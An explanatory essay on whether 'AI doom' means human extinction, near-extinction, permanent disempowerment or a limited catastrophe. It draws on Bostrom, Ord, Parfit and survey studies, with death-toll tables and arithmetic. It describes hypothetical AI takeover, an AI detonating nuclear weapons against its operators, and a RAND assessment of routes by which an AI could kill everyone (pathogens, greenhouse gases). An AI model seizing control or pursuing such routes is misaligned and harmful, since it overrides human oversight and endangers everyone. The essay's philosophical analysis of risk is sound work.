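# Does AI Doom Mean Losing Most of Humanity, or Would a Limited Catastrophe Count?

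## What counts as doom, and the scale of possible harm

"AI doom" is the informal name for the worst outcomes that people fear from advanced artificial intelligence. The word "doom" appears most often in p(doom), a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes doom. After researchers at the AI company Anthropic warned in September 2026 that AI might kill off humanity within a decade, Axios explained in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that some people mean human extinction by "doom", while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society.

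People disagree about whether a catastrophe that humanity survives would count as AI doom. Suppose an AI system, acting against the intentions of the people who run it, sets off three nuclear weapons over cities and kills millions. Governments then regain control and rebuild, and a few decades later the world is about as rich and free as it would have been anyway. Some people would say that those who warned of doom were right, because they warned that AI would slip out of control and kill people on a huge scale. Others would say they were wrong, because they warned of the end of humanity.

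### The terms

Extinction is the death of every human being, with no descendants. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) apply the word strictly, so a catastrophe that kills billions does not qualify if anyone survives. Humanity is not yet extinct even if the last survivors can no longer have children, though further argument about biology and technology may show that it soon will be. The condition about descendants matters because some writers would see a civilisation carried on by human descendants or other successors as a continuation of humanity's story.

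Near-extinction is the death of nearly everyone, leaving survivors who might rebuild. Extinction requires that the survivors die too. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, by Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, divides the path to extinction into three stages and matches a defence to each. Prevention is meant to keep a disaster from starting to cause damage, response to keep it from growing to a global scale, and resilience to keep a global catastrophe from killing everyone. If prevention and response fail, resilience could still prevent extinction.

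An existential catastrophe is an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential or permanently and drastically reduces it, whether or not people die. The idea comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Existential Risks* (2002), he defined an existential risk as the danger of an outcome that would wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord more briefly describes existential risks as those that threaten "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", and he leaves out new dark ages from which humanity could emerge. Greaves surveys other definitions in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*.

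The second half of Bostrom's definition sets no death toll. Bostrom sorts risks by scope (personal, local or global) and by intensity ("endurable" or "terminal"), and an existential risk is both global and terminal. For a single person, both death and a lifetime prison sentence count as terminal, because they radically reduce the chance of living the life that the person hoped for. A world war with conventional weapons, or a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade, would be endurable because humanity could eventually recover, though Bostrom adds that endurable does not mean acceptable. A smaller nuclear exchange, for instance between India and Pakistan, would not be existential on this account, though it could be terminal for the cities under attack.

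"Global catastrophe" has no settled definition. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of possible causes of extinction, cites one proposal that sets the threshold at 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, and another that sets it at 10% of the world's population. *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues, 2016) uses about 10% of the population or a comparable impact. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) also uses roughly 10% for catastrophic risks, provided recovery remains possible. With about 8.2 billion people alive, 10% is 820 million, which is 82 times the 10 million threshold. The table below uses the 10% threshold.

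A limited catastrophe kills anywhere from dozens to many millions of people but leaves most of humanity and its institutions intact. The three detonations count as a limited catastrophe if the recovery happens as described.

Disempowerment is humanity's loss of control over its own future, with or without mass death. It can happen suddenly, through an AI takeover, in which AI systems acting against human intentions seize effectively all power. It can also happen gradually, as people hand over one decision after another to AI.

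### The scale in deaths

| Outcome | Deaths | Share of 8.2 billion | Survivors | Term |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A fatal accident or attack | 50 | 0.0000006% | Almost everyone | Limited catastrophe |
| One destroyed city | 1 million (assumed) | 0.01% | Almost everyone | Limited catastrophe |
| Three nuclear detonations over cities | 3 million (assumed) | 0.04% | Almost everyone | Limited catastrophe |
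| A tenth of humanity | 820 million | 10% | 7.4 billion | Global catastrophe |
| Half of humanity | 4.1 billion | 50% | 4.1 billion | Global catastrophe |
| Nearly everyone | 8.12 billion | 99% | 82 million | Near-extinction |
| All but one in ten thousand | 8.199 billion | 99.99% | 820,000 | Near-extinction |
| Everyone | 8.2 billion | 100% | 0 | Extinction |

The figures for one city and for three detonations assume a round one million deaths per city. The real toll would depend on the size of the weapons and where they fell. A bomb over an empty test range might kill nobody, and three bombs could move the outcome several rows down the table if they started a wider war.

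Past disasters give a sense of scale for the middle of the table. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed between 1% and 5% of the people then alive, according to estimates collected by ÓhÉigeartaigh. The same share today would be 82 to 410 million people. That is below the 10% line, although Grey and Segerie include the pandemic among their historical examples of catastrophe. The Black Death and the sixth-century Plague of Justinian may each have killed closer to one person in six, according to HuffPost, which is above 10% but well below half. The same share today would be about 1.4 billion people.

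The largest projected tolls from known weapons come from models of nuclear winter, the global cooling and crop failure that would follow if soot from burning cities blocked the sun. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports one team's estimate that more than 2 billion people, roughly a quarter of humanity, could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion, roughly three fifths, after one between Russia and the United States. Another team expects less soot and milder effects, so the nuclear war figures in these rows of the table are much less certain than they look.

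Measuring deaths as a share of the world's population can also hide how severe a catastrophe is for particular peoples. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that epidemics brought by European colonists killed 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas. For those peoples, the loss was close to the bottom of the table, whatever its share of the world's population.

In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation, pointed out that a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive. He judged that even a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. Recovery, meaning a return to a technological civilisation with a future comparable to the one lost, would require much more.

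The death tolls in the table are very unevenly spaced. Moving from the three detonations to a tenth of humanity multiplies the deaths by more than 270. Moving from 99.99% to everyone adds 820,000 deaths, fewer than the table's figure for a single destroyed city, but it is the only step that ends the species. Anyone who gives that step far more weight than 820,000 other deaths must be considering something besides the number of deaths.

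The table also records a disaster's final outcome, and a small disaster may be a stage in a larger one. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts a "decisive" path, in which one abrupt event destroys humanity or its prospects, with an "accumulative" path, in which smaller disruptions weaken society's resilience until some trigger causes a collapse with no recovery. On the accumulative path, someone who classified each disruption as it happened would record a series of limited catastrophes without recognizing that they were part of an existential one.

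### Why disempowerment has no row

Disempowerment has no fixed place in the table because death tolls do not measure it. Sienicki and Sienicki describe humanity's condition along three dimensions: whether people survive, whether civilisation keeps the capacities it needs, and whether people have meaningful influence over their future. They write that "Large, healthy populations could remain permanently disempowered", while a disaster with an extraordinary death toll might leave survivors a workable way to recover.

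The Effective Altruism Forum post *quick polls on agi doom* asked readers to pick the mildest outcome they would still call doom from a list of scenarios involving artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities or better. In one scenario, the AGI takes control without bloodshed and stops humans from settling space, and human welfare rises rapidly. In another, it keeps about a thousand people alive in a space station forever. Humanity loses control in both, but no one is killed in the first, while the second belongs below the 99.99% row if everyone else has died. About 80% of the 21 people who answered did not count disempowerment as doom.

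Sienicki and Sienicki define permanent disempowerment as humanity losing both its influence and every realistic means of restoring it. Ordinary reliance on machines does not meet this definition, because people keep the power to take back the decisions they delegate. Permanent disempowerment could happen gradually, they suggest, as institutions pass decisions to automated systems that are more efficient or reliable. Each transfer might be reasonable on its own, but together the transfers would weaken the bodies through which people could object or change course, even if officials kept their formal authority. Permanence is hard to prove, because a long period without control, or a failure to recover by a particular date, does not show that recovery is impossible.

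A little probability theory shows what an estimate loses if it covers only violent disasters. Let *C* be a civilisation-scale catastrophe that AI brings about, and let *E* be any existential outcome: extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent disempowerment. Let *Q* be the probability that humanity avoids all three, given that *C* has happened. Sienicki and Sienicki split the total as follows:

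P(*E*) = P(*C*) × (1 − *Q*) + P(*E* without *C*)

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a catastrophe is 20% and that humanity would avoid an existential outcome in 90% of such catastrophes. The chance of an existential outcome through catastrophe is then 2%. If there is also a 5% chance that people permanently lose control without a catastrophe, the total is 7%, and most of that risk comes from futures that need not involve mass death. Someone who considered only how AI might kill people would estimate 2% or less.

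According to the forum essay *Levels of Doom*, many arguments for expecting extinction still apply, with small changes, if the AI cares just enough about people to keep them alive. Showing that some humans would survive therefore doesn't answer someone who considers disempowerment similarly bad. The essay also notes that many people don't consider it that bad, because they already feel they have little power over the world and are all right with that.

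### Four questions inside one

Asking whether the people who warned of doom "would have been right" about the three detonations raises four questions. Does the outcome fit the word as they used it? How bad is it morally, compared with other outcomes? What will AI probably cause? And what scale of harm, at what probability, justifies action? One disaster would be evidence on the third question but would not settle it. Someone can consistently hold that the detonations were not doom, that they were among the worst crimes or accidents in history, that they made extinction look somewhat more likely than before, and that a far smaller danger would have justified strict controls.

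Vermeer's article reports on a RAND team that asked only whether an AI could kill every human being, setting aside whether it would try. The team concluded that an AI probably could not do this with nuclear weapons, because some people would most likely survive even if it launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads in the world. They did find engineered pathogens and very powerful greenhouse gases to be plausible routes to extinction, though immensely difficult ones. The nuclear finding concerns only whether anyone would survive. It has no bearing on how bad the deaths of billions would be, or on how much effort should go into keeping AI away from launch systems, though a reader could easily take it as reassurance that an AI with access to warheads is not a serious worry.

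Vermeer avoids that mistake. The article calls a nuclear war of this kind "cataclysmic", recommends cutting the number of nuclear weapons, and supports investment in AI safety research even for readers who doubt that AI could cause extinction. Vermeer also doesn't think the possibility of extinction is enough to justify halting AI development, because people care a great deal about AI's likely benefits. That judgement is open to dispute, since it depends on weighing benefits against risks, and a study of whether extinction is feasible provides only part of the information needed to do so.

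Some people reserve "doom" for the death of everyone or nearly everyone. Others apply it to any permanent loss of humanity's future, even if billions of people live on in comfort. A third group holds that a limited catastrophe, which humanity survives and overcomes, is bad enough to justify alarm about AI. This third view is mainly about grounds for action, and a person who holds it can accept either definition of doom.

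## The case for counting only the death of everyone or nearly everyone

Some of the most prominent people who warn about AI predict the death of every human being. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how superintelligent systems (AIs smarter than any human) might behave, and Nate Soares is its president. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that if anyone builds such a system with anything like current techniques, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die", and they say they do not mean this as hyperbole. If a superintelligence caused the three detonations and humanity recovered, their prediction would, by any ordinary reading, have failed, though detonations caused by a much weaker system would not test it.

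*So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, an online supplement to the book, allows for exceptions. It compares the book's title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison, when a brilliant doctor might just save the friend but leave them paralysed. It treats AI killing everyone as overwhelmingly more likely than AI leaving survivors, and expects most scenarios with survivors to be catastrophic anyway. So the forecast is that everyone dies, but some outcomes with survivors would also count as terrible. Others who worry about AI reject that forecast. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* puts the chance of human extinction at about 25% if AI takes over.

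Ordinary usage supports the strict definition, but it doesn't settle whether doom requires the death of everyone or only nearly everyone. People would call a forty-person expedition doomed even if two members made it home, but usually not if thirty-nine did. Someone who heard a warning that AI would doom humanity, and then saw 99% of people die, would be unlikely to call the warning false.

### A warning that can turn out wrong

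Counting only the death of everyone or nearly everyone also makes a warning easier to check. If any serious accident involving AI counted as doom, a forecaster could predict the end of humanity and claim to have been right after a disaster that killed fifty people.

The economist Bryan Caplan, who thought the danger overblown, settled on such a test in a bet with Yudkowsky (Caplan 2017). Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 up front. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI that is not aligned with human interests ends the world before 1 January 2030. Under the terms, the world has not ended if there are "still biological humans running around on the surface of the Earth". Yudkowsky would therefore still owe the money after the three detonations, or after a plague that killed 99.99% of people.

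The optimist has to pay first because nobody could collect after extinction. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan describes a second wager on the same terms, in which Greg Colbourn receives $250 up front and owes $500 later. These bets test a warning better than they measure belief. Doubling $100 over thirteen years is a return of about 5.5% a year above inflation, so someone who saw no danger might accept the money as a loan.

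Specifying what doom meant also revealed a disagreement that the shared word had hidden. The forum post *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* quotes Colbourn's estimate that doom is about 90% likely if AI reaches broadly human-level ability. The other bettor doubted that "doom in the sense of human extinction" was nearly that likely, and guessed that the yearly risk was one in ten million. Their €10,000 bet was on whether AI would kill everyone by the end of 2027.

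Even this test doesn't match extinction exactly. If the only survivors were people whom an AI kept in a space station, humanity would not be extinct, but Yudkowsky's opponent could no longer rely on the clause about people on the Earth's surface. Another clause, which Caplan reprinted in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, covers the diversion of most of humanity's "cosmic resource endowment", meaning the resources humanity might one day use in space. Whoever drafted the terms was evidently thinking about the lost future as well as about survivors.

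Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, offer a different reason to keep extinction separate. They object that much research on existential risk defines its subject by the loss of enormous future value. This definition, they argue, depends on utilitarian, transhumanist and longtermist assumptions that most people do not share. (Transhumanists hope to transform human beings through technology, and longtermists give great moral weight to the far future.) People can judge whether anyone is still alive without sharing these assumptions. The best-known philosophical support for the strict definition concerns a separate question, how bad extinction would be.

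### Parfit's three outcomes

Near the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit asks readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each outcome is worse than the one before. Parfit expected most people to see the larger difference between peace and the war that kills 99%, but he thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater".

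Parfit's reason was how long the future could be. The Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If that whole possible history were compressed into one day, ten thousand years of civilisation would take up less than a second. A war that killed 99% of people might leave survivors who could continue that history, while a war that killed everyone would end it.

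Parfit thought that two different groups would agree with him. Classical utilitarians, who judge outcomes by their total happiness, would regret the loss of all the happiness that future people would have had. The other group cares little about total happiness and much more about science, art and progress towards a just world, and the highest achievements in these would probably come in future centuries. People can therefore accept the argument without valuing others only for the happiness they experience, but they must assume that something of great value lies ahead and that a surviving 1% of humanity could still reach it.

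### When the last step is the greater loss

The argument can be put in numbers. Let *N* be the 8.2 billion people now alive, *F* the number of future lives that would follow peace, and *r* the chance that the survivors of the 99% war recover and have a comparable future. Count each death now and each missing future life as one loss. The expected losses are then:

- From peace to 99% killed: 0.99*N* + (1 − *r*)*F*
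- From 99% to 100% killed: 0.01*N* + *rF*

The war that kills 99% takes 8.12 billion lives at once and puts the future at risk. Killing the remaining 1% takes another 82 million lives and removes whatever chance of a future was left. Subtracting one line from the other shows that the last step is the greater loss only if

(2*r* − 1)*F* > 0.98*N*, or about 8 billion.

The number of future lives needed depends heavily on *r*:

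| Chance that survivors recover | Future lives needed for the last step to be the greater loss |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | 8 billion |
| 90% | 10 billion |
| 75% | 16 billion |
| 60% | 40 billion |
| 51% | 400 billion |
| 50% or less | No number is enough |

Parfit's ranking therefore holds only if recovery is more likely than not. If the chance of recovery is below one half, a larger future doesn't help, because it increases the expected loss from the 99% war more than the expected loss from killing the survivors. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) quotes Bostrom's conservative estimate of at least 10^16 future lives, or ten million billion. On that estimate, if the survivors had a 40% chance of recovery, the war that killed 99% of people would account for most of the expected loss, about 6 million billion lives. Killing the survivors would add about 4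 million billion.

Extinction would still be far worse than near-extinction in that case. With a future of that size, even a one-in-a-million chance of recovery is worth ten billion future lives, more than a hundred times the 82 million people who die in the last step. The claim that killing the last survivors is vastly worse than 82 million other deaths is therefore much easier to defend than the stronger claim that it is worse than everything that came before.

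The calculation also assumes that peace guarantees the whole future. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad criticises this kind of assumption. He argues that estimates of the value of reducing existential risk often ignore background risk from other dangers, neglect how populations change, and focus on cumulative risk over a very long time instead of the risk in a given period. Correcting these mistakes makes the estimates much smaller.

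Suppose humanity faced a 10% chance of extinction every century from other causes, before and after any recovery. It would last about ten more centuries on average. Assuming, for illustration, ten billion lives a century, *F* would be 100 billion instead of 10^16. Parfit's ranking would still hold if the chance of recovery were above about 54%. Thorstad's corrections therefore weaken claims that preventing extinction outweighs every other cause much more than they weaken the claim that the last 1% of deaths matters most.

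Parfit's ranking cannot justify drawing the line at "nearly everyone". If survivors have a 90% chance of recovery and 10^16 lives lie ahead, a war that kills 99% of people accounts for about a tenth of the total loss, and killing the survivors accounts for the other nine tenths. Near-extinction is then morally closer to peace than to extinction. Anyone who relies on Parfit to put extinction in a class of its own should leave near-extinction out of that class.

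If recovery is very unlikely, near-extinction is almost as bad as extinction because the survivors have lost their future. This has little to do with how many people died, so a disaster that killed far fewer people but had the same effect would belong in the same class. Depending on *r*, the arithmetic supports drawing the line at the death of everyone or at the loss of the future, but not at the death of most people.

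### Whether missing future lives are a loss

So far, a life that never begins has counted as a loss equal to a death today. Few people would intuitively weigh the two equally, but Parfit's ranking can still hold if a missing future life matters far less. Let *v* be the weight of a missing future life compared with a present death, so that the condition becomes (2*r* − 1)*vF* > 8 billion. With 10^16 future lives and a 90% chance of recovery, *v* only has to exceed about one millionth.

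The ranking fails if *v* is exactly zero, as it is on a simple person-affecting view. On that view, one outcome is worse than another only if it is worse for somebody, and never existing isn't worse for anybody. The war that kills 99% of people then takes 8.12 billion lives, and killing the remaining 1% takes another 82 million, so the first loss is 99 times as large. Violent extinction is still the worst outcome because it kills the most people, but it differs from the 99% war only in the number killed.

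Parfit's main objection to such views comes from the non-identity problem. Our choices affect who will be born as well as how well people will live. Suppose a society adopts a cheap energy policy that causes a disaster centuries later. Under a safer policy, different people would have met and had different children, so the victims would never have existed. If their lives are still worth living, the cheap policy was worse for none of them. In a recorded talk, Parfit said that such a policy could clearly be wrong, and concluded that these effects are just as bad even if they are worse for no one. He admitted that some who have written about the problem disagree.

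This is a serious problem for the simple view, but the argument doesn't fully extend to extinction. In the energy example, people will exist whichever policy society chooses, and some of them will suffer a disaster, whereas after extinction nobody exists. A person can hold both that we must not leave future people with terrible lives and that we have no duty to make sure future people exist.

Parfit also had no complete theory to replace the one he rejected. He wanted a principle that would solve the non-identity problem without implying what he called the Repugnant Conclusion, that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one with excellent lives. In *Reasons and Persons* he called the missing principle Theory X and wrote that he had so far failed to find it. Classical utilitarianism gives future lives enough weight for the calculation, but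 it implies the Repugnant Conclusion. Readers who value art, science and justice for their own sake can avoid this problem, but they then have to say how much those things are worth against billions of deaths.

*Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?* (Roberts 2025) gives a more careful version of the person-affecting reply. In it, the philosopher Melinda Roberts responds to Jeff McMahan, who regards human extinction as "the worst of all practically possible events". McMahan draws on Jonathan Glover's case in which everyone takes a pill that makes their life as good as possible but leaves them infertile. In Roberts's illustration, existing people have a wellbeing of 10 if they all take the pill. If many refuse, existing people have a wellbeing of 8, but many future people also live, at 10. McMahan thinks that everyone taking the pill makes things worse. Since it is better for everyone alive,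 the explanation must involve the future people who would have had good lives.

Roberts agrees with McMahan that possible people matter for their own sake and that a happy existence is a benefit to the person who has it. But McMahan's argument also depends on the claim that a person's loss counts against an outcome in which that person never exists. Roberts proposes instead that a loss counts against an outcome only if the person who suffers it does or will exist in that outcome.

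McMahan can reply that almost everyone agrees it would be bad to create a child whose life would be miserable, and that if this possible child's interests count, a possible happy child's interests should too. But Roberts's rule treats the two cases differently. The miserable child exists in the outcome where the suffering occurs, so the suffering counts against that outcome. The happy child misses out on a good life only in an outcome where the child never exists, so that loss doesn't count.

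Roberts's position is therefore neutral about extinction, other things being equal. A massacre would still be bad, because the people an AI kills exist and lose the rest of their lives. But a contented last generation, all of whom had taken Glover's pill, would not have made things worse. Readers who find that impossible to believe have a reason to give missing lives some weight, and if the future is large, even a very small weight is enough to support Parfit's conclusion. Readers who find it acceptable have no reason to treat the last 1% of deaths as special. Roberts's argument shows that McMahan has to defend an extra step, though not that the step is false.

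Suffering-focused views, which give priority to preventing suffering, raise a different problem, because more future lives strengthen Parfit's case only if those lives are good on balance. If the future would contain enough misery, *v* could be negative, and a long recovery after a 99% catastrophe might be worse than extinction. This would not excuse killing the survivors, and someone can give priority to preventing suffering without expecting the future to be so bad. But someone with a suffering-focused view might fear a future of mass suffering far more than an empty one, and would have little reason to reserve "doom" for extinction.

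### What could justify a line at "most"

People alive today have a simple reason to treat the death of 99% of humanity and the death of everyone alike. Someone who does not know whether they would survive has a 99% chance of dying in the first case and is certain to die in the second. Almost all their family and friends would die in either case. Someone who asks what AI might do to them and the people they love will reasonably regard both outcomes as the end of the world.

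That explains why near-extinction belongs close to extinction, but it doesn't set a sharp boundary. A catastrophe that kills 60% is worse for people now alive than one that kills 40%, just as 40% is worse than 20%. Above 50%, a person is more likely to die than survive, which at least makes 50% a recognisable line. It would be strange, though, to call a disaster doom if it killed 4.2 billion people but not if it killed 4 billion.

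Extinction might also deprive present people of something they would keep if a few survivors carried on. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler has argued that much of what people care about depends on there being others after them. A scientist may work on a disease that nobody will cure for a century, and parents may hope for grandchildren. These activities could lose much of their point for a generation that knew it was the last. People who give no independent weight to the unborn could therefore still treat extinction as special. Like Parfit's argument, however, this one favours drawing the line at the death of everyone rather than nearly everyone.

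A better defence of "most" concerns institutions. Governments can respond to the loss of a city because other cities still have hospitals, food, soldiers and people who know how to run a power grid. At some death toll, too few of these may be left for anyone to organise a response. A disaster that passes this point differs in kind from a smaller one, and it is reasonable to want a word for it. In Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg's terms, response has failed and resilience is the only remaining defence.

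The death toll at which this happens is hard to identify, and there is no reason for it to be exactly half of humanity. An attack that killed 5% of people, including most officials and engineers, might damage institutions more than a disease that killed 30% at random. And if an AI had already taken control of governments, they could not respond even if nobody had died. "Most" would then be a rough stand-in for the loss of any ability to respond. It could still be useful in a forecast, since deaths are easier to count than institutional capacity is to measure, but a forecaster who adopts it should give a number.

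### How people judge the last step

Schubert and colleagues were the first to test Parfit's guess about public opinion directly, by asking people about a modified version of his three outcomes. They replaced "peace" with "no catastrophe" because they worried that "peace" had pleasant associations, and they didn't specify the kind of catastrophe. They also reduced the death toll in the middle outcome from 99% to 80% to make recovery more plausible. This makes the condition in the calculation easier to meet, because (2*r* − 1)*F* has to exceed about 5 billion instead of 8 billion.

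The researchers randomly assigned the 1,251 participants in the main British study to one of five versions of the question. Participants first ranked the outcomes. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and the death of everyone worst then said whether the difference in badness was greater between no catastrophe and 80% of people dying, or between 80% and 100% dying. The researchers described people who chose the second difference as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

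In the plain version, 23% of participants judged extinction uniquely bad. Other participants read about zebras instead of humans, or about a catastrophe that left people sterile without killing them. Another group was reminded to consider the long-term consequences and told that humanity could have a long future and might recover if some people survived. The last group read a utopian version, in which humanity would have a very long and happy future unless everyone died. Schubert and colleagues repeated the full experiment with 855 Americans, and ran the plain and utopian versions with Oxford students and with people who considered existential risk their most important cause.

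| Version | UK public | US public | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Utopian future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit was right about most people's first reaction. The pattern held in both countries, although the American result for sterilisation did not differ significantly from the plain version. Schubert and colleagues think that participants focus on the immediate victims and neglect the long-term consequences. The effect of the reminder supports this, since it roughly doubled the share who agreed with Parfit without telling them that the future would be good or that recovery was likely.

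The utopian version stipulated that humanity would recover from the 80% catastrophe, that the future would be very long, and that life would be better in every conceivable way. In the calculation, this set *r* to 100% and made *F* both large and happy. Because these changes were made together, we can't tell which of them caused the jump to 77%. In a 2018 talk on the experiments, Schubert suggested that pessimism about both the future and recovery might partly explain the answers to the plain version. If so, some participants disagreed with Parfit about facts rather than ethics.

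The sterilisation results are harder to explain that way. If 80% of people could not have children, about 1.6 billion still could. Nobody would have been killed and every city and university would be intact, so recovery would be easy to imagine. Anyone who gave much weight to future lives should have found the last step worse, but 53% of the British participants who answered, and 71% of the Americans, did not. Some may have been thinking of the distress of people who wanted children. Others may not regard the absence of future generations as a great loss, as Roberts's position would allow.

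The percentages also leave out everyone who ranked the outcomes differently, which in the plain version was 17% of the British participants and about a third of the Oxford students. Some of them may have misread the question, and some may have thought extinction better than a ruined world. Only 28 people in the existential-risk group answered the final question in the plain version. Schubert and colleagues recruited that group partly through the Effective Altruism Newsletter, whose readers were likely to know Parfit's argument already.

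The clearest lesson is that many people do not have a settled view. Schubert, in a blog post on *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, described the public's judgements as possibly "relatively unstable", because small changes in wording had large effects. Participants who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were somewhat more likely to side with Parfit, but that is weak evidence that he was right. Participants were also asked how bad the outcomes were, not which ones they would call doom, and someone can think that most of the badness comes with the first 80% of deaths and still use "doom" only for the death of everyone.

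People seem to value humanity's survival for reasons other than the number of happy lives. In *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues report that participants preferred a small population that lasted a very long time, for example a million people at a time for 300,000 years, to a larger population that lasted a shorter time. For someone with this preference, extinction is special even if they have no interest in maximising *F*, because they care that humanity continues. Near-extinction with a good chance of recovery would also look less like doom to them.

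However, people do not put survival first when they have to rank it against other goals. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked 251 Americans to rank eight issues by how much priority society should give them. Reducing the risk of extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transport and car crashes. Participants disagreed about it more than about any other issue. In a separate survey, 63% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority of governments and society, but they did not have to weigh it against anything else.

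Participants ranked extinction low even though they did not think it almost impossible. The median American in that separate survey gave it a 5% chance within a hundred years, and the median Chinese participant gave it 15% this century. For extinction to deserve the highest priority, the median American said its probability would have to be 30%, and the median Chinese participant said 40%.

Coleman and colleagues then tried to change these judgements. They first asked some people how likely the death of everyone in a city of one million would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. This reduced the median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but had no significant effect on how people ranked extinction against healthcare and other issues. A short course in multiplying an event's probability by its consequences did not raise the priority people gave to extinction either.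 The researchers suggest that people's priorities may be relatively fixed, though they did not closely examine how much participants cared about relieving present suffering compared with protecting future generations. They also did not ask people to weigh extinction against a catastrophe with survivors, which would be the most relevant comparison for deciding what counts as doom.

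## The case for counting a permanently lost future, whatever the death toll

Parfit thought extinction far worse than a war with survivors because extinction would cut off a very long future. Other events could cut off the same future, and some of them would kill nobody. Bostrom and Ord therefore define the worst outcomes by what happens to humanity's prospects, and *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) applies their idea to AI systems that take power from people. On this view, mass death is neither necessary nor sufficient for doom. Permanent control by AI systems could count as doom even if they kept all 8.2 billion people alive. A war that killed 99% of people would be the worst event in human history, but it would not count as doom if the survivors rebuilt.

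### Definitions without a death toll

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) revised his definition of an existential risk to one that threatens either the premature extinction of the intelligent life that began on Earth or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". The second condition excludes disasters from which humanity recovers and small losses of potential. The word "desirable" matters because a civilisation could become huge and powerful without containing much that is worth having.

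Bostrom points out that the two world wars, the 1918 influenza pandemic and the Holocaust barely show up on a graph of world population over the last century. He argues that an existential catastrophe would be so bad mainly because it would destroy the future, and that it would be a mistake to picture it as a deeper dip in the same graph.

He sorts existential catastrophes into four classes using the idea of technological maturity, the point at which a civilisation's productivity and control over nature are close to the highest levels it could feasibly reach.

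- **Human extinction:** humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity.
- **Permanent stagnation:** humanity survives but never reaches maturity. Civilisation might collapse for good, collapse and recover in an endless cycle, or simply stop advancing.
- **Flawed realisation:** humanity reaches maturity in a way that permanently wastes most of what it could have achieved.
- **Subsequent ruination:** humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later ruins them for good.

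Stagnation and flawed realisation need not involve any deaths. Bostrom allows that progress might level off somewhat above the present standard, so people could live for ever in a world slightly richer than ours and still have suffered an existential catastrophe. One of his examples of flawed realisation is a wealthy civilisation of machines that have replaced people but are not conscious. Slow progress does not worry him much. He calls even a delay of several million years "brief" if humanity eventually fulfils its potential.

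Ord, in *The Precipice*, describes the destruction of humanity's long-term potential as getting locked into a bad set of futures. These could be a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or an "unrecoverable dystopia" in which civilisation survives in a terrible form with little or no value. Ord's dystopia sounds much worse than Bostrom's comfortable plateau, and many people who would call the dystopia doom would hesitate to call the plateau that.

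Ord and Bostrom don't use "humanity" to mean only *Homo sapiens*. Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes Ord as explaining that the definitions are not meant to exclude the value of other animals or of humanity's successors. Bostrom adds that if our descendants became another species, this need not be a catastrophe and might be very desirable.

Cremer and Kemp complain that such definitions rest on utilitarian and transhumanist assumptions. The complaint is partly fair here, since technological maturity is an odd goal for anyone who does not share those assumptions. But Bostrom also gives reasons that do not depend on them. He quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who sees humanity's future as a vast shared project that includes the search for knowledge, the hope for a more just society, and people's interest in their grandchildren's lives. He adds that people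 may have a duty to pass on what earlier generations left them.

Bostrom's most useful argument for the case of AI is that we may not yet know what the best futures look like, so we have good reason to preserve our ability to find out and to change course. Suppose a perfectly reliable genie offered humanity any future it wanted, and everyone agreed on one. They might still choose badly and have no way to correct the mistake. A permanently disempowered humanity would be in a similar position because, even if its life were pleasant, it could not act on anything it later learned about how to live.

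### Greaves's search for a definition

Greaves, a philosopher at Oxford, tests several definitions of existential catastrophe. The simplest is the extinction of the human species. But humanity will eventually die out anyway, because the universe will one day be unable to support life, so only premature extinction can be a catastrophe. Even then, human extinction might not be a catastrophe if the species evolved into something else or its successors lived well on other planets. Greaves therefore arrives at the premature extinction of intelligent, sentient life that originated on Earth.

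This is clearer, but it leaves out several of the cases that worry people most. A nuclear war or pandemic might leave a small population living at subsistence level, and technological civilisation might never emerge again. A totalitarian regime might use advanced technology to keep the whole world in misery permanently. Extreme climate change might permanently reduce the number of people the Earth can support without making extinction any more likely. Greaves also notes that some people, including some with person-affecting views, doubt whether extinction would be bad at all. They too would probably want a term that covers a permanent world tyranny.

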